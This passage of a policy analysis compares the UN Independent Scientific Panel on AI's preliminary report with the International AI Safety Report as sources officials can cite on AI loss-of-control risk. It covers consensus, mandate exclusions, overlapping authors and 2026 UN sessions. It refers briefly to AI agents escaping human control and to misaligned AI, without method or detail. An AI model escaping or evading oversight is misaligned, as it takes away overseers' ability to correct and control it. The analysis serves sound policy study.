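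The UN Panel's evidence is newer in other respects, with figures up to May 2026. The members estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while the Report gives seven months. They also describe how AI research itself could lead to loss of control. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The members wrote that this makes loss of control more likely, because people would find it harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart them. Andy Burnham raised a similar worry with MPs in November.

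### Missing disagreement and hints of policy

The UN Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but its preliminary report does not mention that some experts find loss of control implausible. Tucker and colleagues call the result a "smoothed broad consensus". A critic can embarrass an official who cites the preliminary report by pointing to the experts it leaves out. An official who cites the International AI Safety Report avoids this problem because it includes their view.

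The list of evidence gaps similarly omits loss of control, though it includes jobs, biological weapons, energy use and several other subjects on which the members can't yet draw confident conclusions. They present the list as a set of examples, so an official couldn't cite the omission as evidence that they consider the question settled.

Ressa argued that the text errs towards caution. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they move towards the centre instead of the most alarming claim, so readers are getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Chris Field gave a similar explanation for the measured tone of the IPCC's summaries. Ressa also called the contents the minimum on which all the members agree, but in the disclaimer the members claim only broad agreement and expect nobody to endorse every point. An official therefore can't claim that all 40, including the Chinese,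 Russian and American members, accept the paragraph on loss of control.

A civil servant citing the UN Panel also has to watch for sentences that sound like recommendations. Its members wrote that agentic AI "demands action", and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to take account of who controls an agent. They also call a UN-based forum for dialogue between developers, states and scientists "one promising option", and a hostile colleague could object that a UN body is promoting a role for the UN. The Report contains less advice of this kind. The civil servant can avoid the problem by quoting only the Panel's findings.

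### Whether a wider mandate helps

The preliminary report's wider range of subjects probably makes it interesting to more governments, a quality Cash and colleagues would call salience. Bengio told reporters that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, the concentration of power, and sovereignty. In February, China had urged the UN Panel to treat capacity building as a core issue. An official in a country with these priorities can start with the parts of the preliminary report her minister already cares about, then turn to loss of control.

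The drawback is that loss of control has to compete with other topics for space, and critics can object to however much it gets. Tucker and colleagues think that the members gave too much prominence to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to harms that existing systems already cause. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the UN Panel's best-known members. They don't name Bengio, but a colleague might bring him up when an official cites the panel.

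The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a council of states approve the text, partly because the subject is so broad. The UN Panel has that broad scope but no such council.

The UN Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and this exclusion became firmer during the negotiations. One draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), stated only that earlier commitments applied to the non-military domain. The next revision specified that the resolution itself "does not touch" military development or use. The final version applies the exclusion to the Panel's activities as well.

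This makes the preliminary report a poor choice for a defence official. If she is worried about an AI agent escaping control on a military network, she has to rely on findings about civilian agents. The technology may be much the same, but a colleague can object that the General Assembly told these scientists to stay out of defence matters.

The UN Panel's future is about as uncertain as the Report's. Its members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly is due to review the UN's digital agreement in 2027 and may decide then whether to continue the Panel's work.

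### Two reports and one chair

The two assessments have separate origins but overlap more than that suggests. The UN Panel lists the Report twice in its references. It cites the Report on the evidence dilemma, on companies' control over safety testing, and when it introduces loss of control as a risk of misaligned AI. Mila, which supplies part of the Report's Secretariat, says several members of its community contributed to the Panel's preliminary report. An official who cites both documents as separate confirmations could be accused of double counting, as could one who pairs the Report with the letters Bengio signed.

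The objection is weaker for the UN Panel than for the letters. Bengio chose the Report's writers but not the Panel's members, and he is one of 40 and shares the chair with a journalist. If the others had thought his concerns exaggerated, they could have cut them from the preliminary report. The published text contains no notes of dissent, so it doesn't show whether anyone tried.

If an official cites both documents, a sceptic may quote the Report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, then the UN Panel's statement that the risk is growing and current oversight can't manage it, and ask which one Bengio believes. The statements are compatible, because the Report covers only severe scenarios, while the UN Panel was discussing agents in general and had not defined "loss of control". The UN Panel's evidence is also about five months newer. This answer is reasonable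 but takes time to give, and the official could avoid the question by citing only one document.

The UN Panel's most direct statement about loss of control is a definition, looser than the Report's, in its September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. Oweke notes that the Panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An official who quotes the definition should give the brief's date and title, so that nobody mistakes it for the annual report.

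Bengio also speaks for himself. On 23 September he told the Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions", according to his published text. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he called for licensing the most advanced AI. The UN Panel is not allowed to recommend such a policy, and the Report does not recommend it. Yet The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) introduced him as the UN Panel's co-chair, so a reader could easily conclude that the UN's scientists want licences. An official who cites the UN Panel should be ready to explain that it has taken no position on licensing.

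### What governments cited at the UN

Secretary-General António Guterres made the first prominent use of the preliminary report at its launch. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the UN Panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind, a description that Tucker and colleagues disputed a week later. He told governments not to wait and said nobody could now claim not to have known. But the only lesson he drew was that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have. He cited the report on governance in general and left loss of control to the co-chairs.

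The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting with no power to make rules, opened in Geneva five days later. The United Nations expected more than 30 members of the UN Panel to attend. No government is known to have cited either report there when discussing loss of control, but newspapers did not cover many of the delegates' statements.

By September, concern about AI was common enough at the UN that an official hardly needed a citation to raise it. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during that month's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. The Security Council then discussed loss of control at its meeting on 23 September. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report of the session, *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, describes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei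 each naming it as one of two main dangers.

Replying to the company heads, Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that technology leaders were making it clear that governments couldn't leave preventing disasters to them alone, and that they were right. His government had commissioned the Report, but in the remarks Asharq Al-Awsat quotes he relied on the executives in the room rather than on it. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied by comparing AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the start of the atomic age. Asharq Al-Awsat linked the session to the UN Panel's brief, published days earlier, but neither minister mentions the brief in the quoted remarks.

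Michael Kratsios of the White House argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology people don't yet fully understand, according to 444.hu's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for regulatory frameworks, crisis management and more cooperation. Both reports describe the evidence dilemma, so Kratsios could have quoted either one on how little scientists know, and Fu could have quoted either on the danger of waiting.

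Officials in the more than 20 countries that signed that month's letter on keeping AI under human control needed either report less. An official whose manager thinks the idea is science fiction can point out that their own government signed a letter about it.

On 23 November Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. The summit also called for more investment in AI in the global South, and participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. The organisers were not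 seeking a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

Guterres could have cited the UN's own scientific panel in Bridgetown, but WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) does not mention it. The article reports that he supported his warning with recent cyberattacks, technological outages and what leading AI developers had said about existential risk. The developers were better known than the panel, and by November their warnings had been in the news for months.

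Guterres spoke more about power than about losing control of AI. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he describes AI as driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Many governments at the summit also had more immediate worries. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy whose office coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, said that high-income countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. An official in a country without such a team could use these figures to ask for one, and cite the UN Panel on the weakness of current oversight to explain its purpose.
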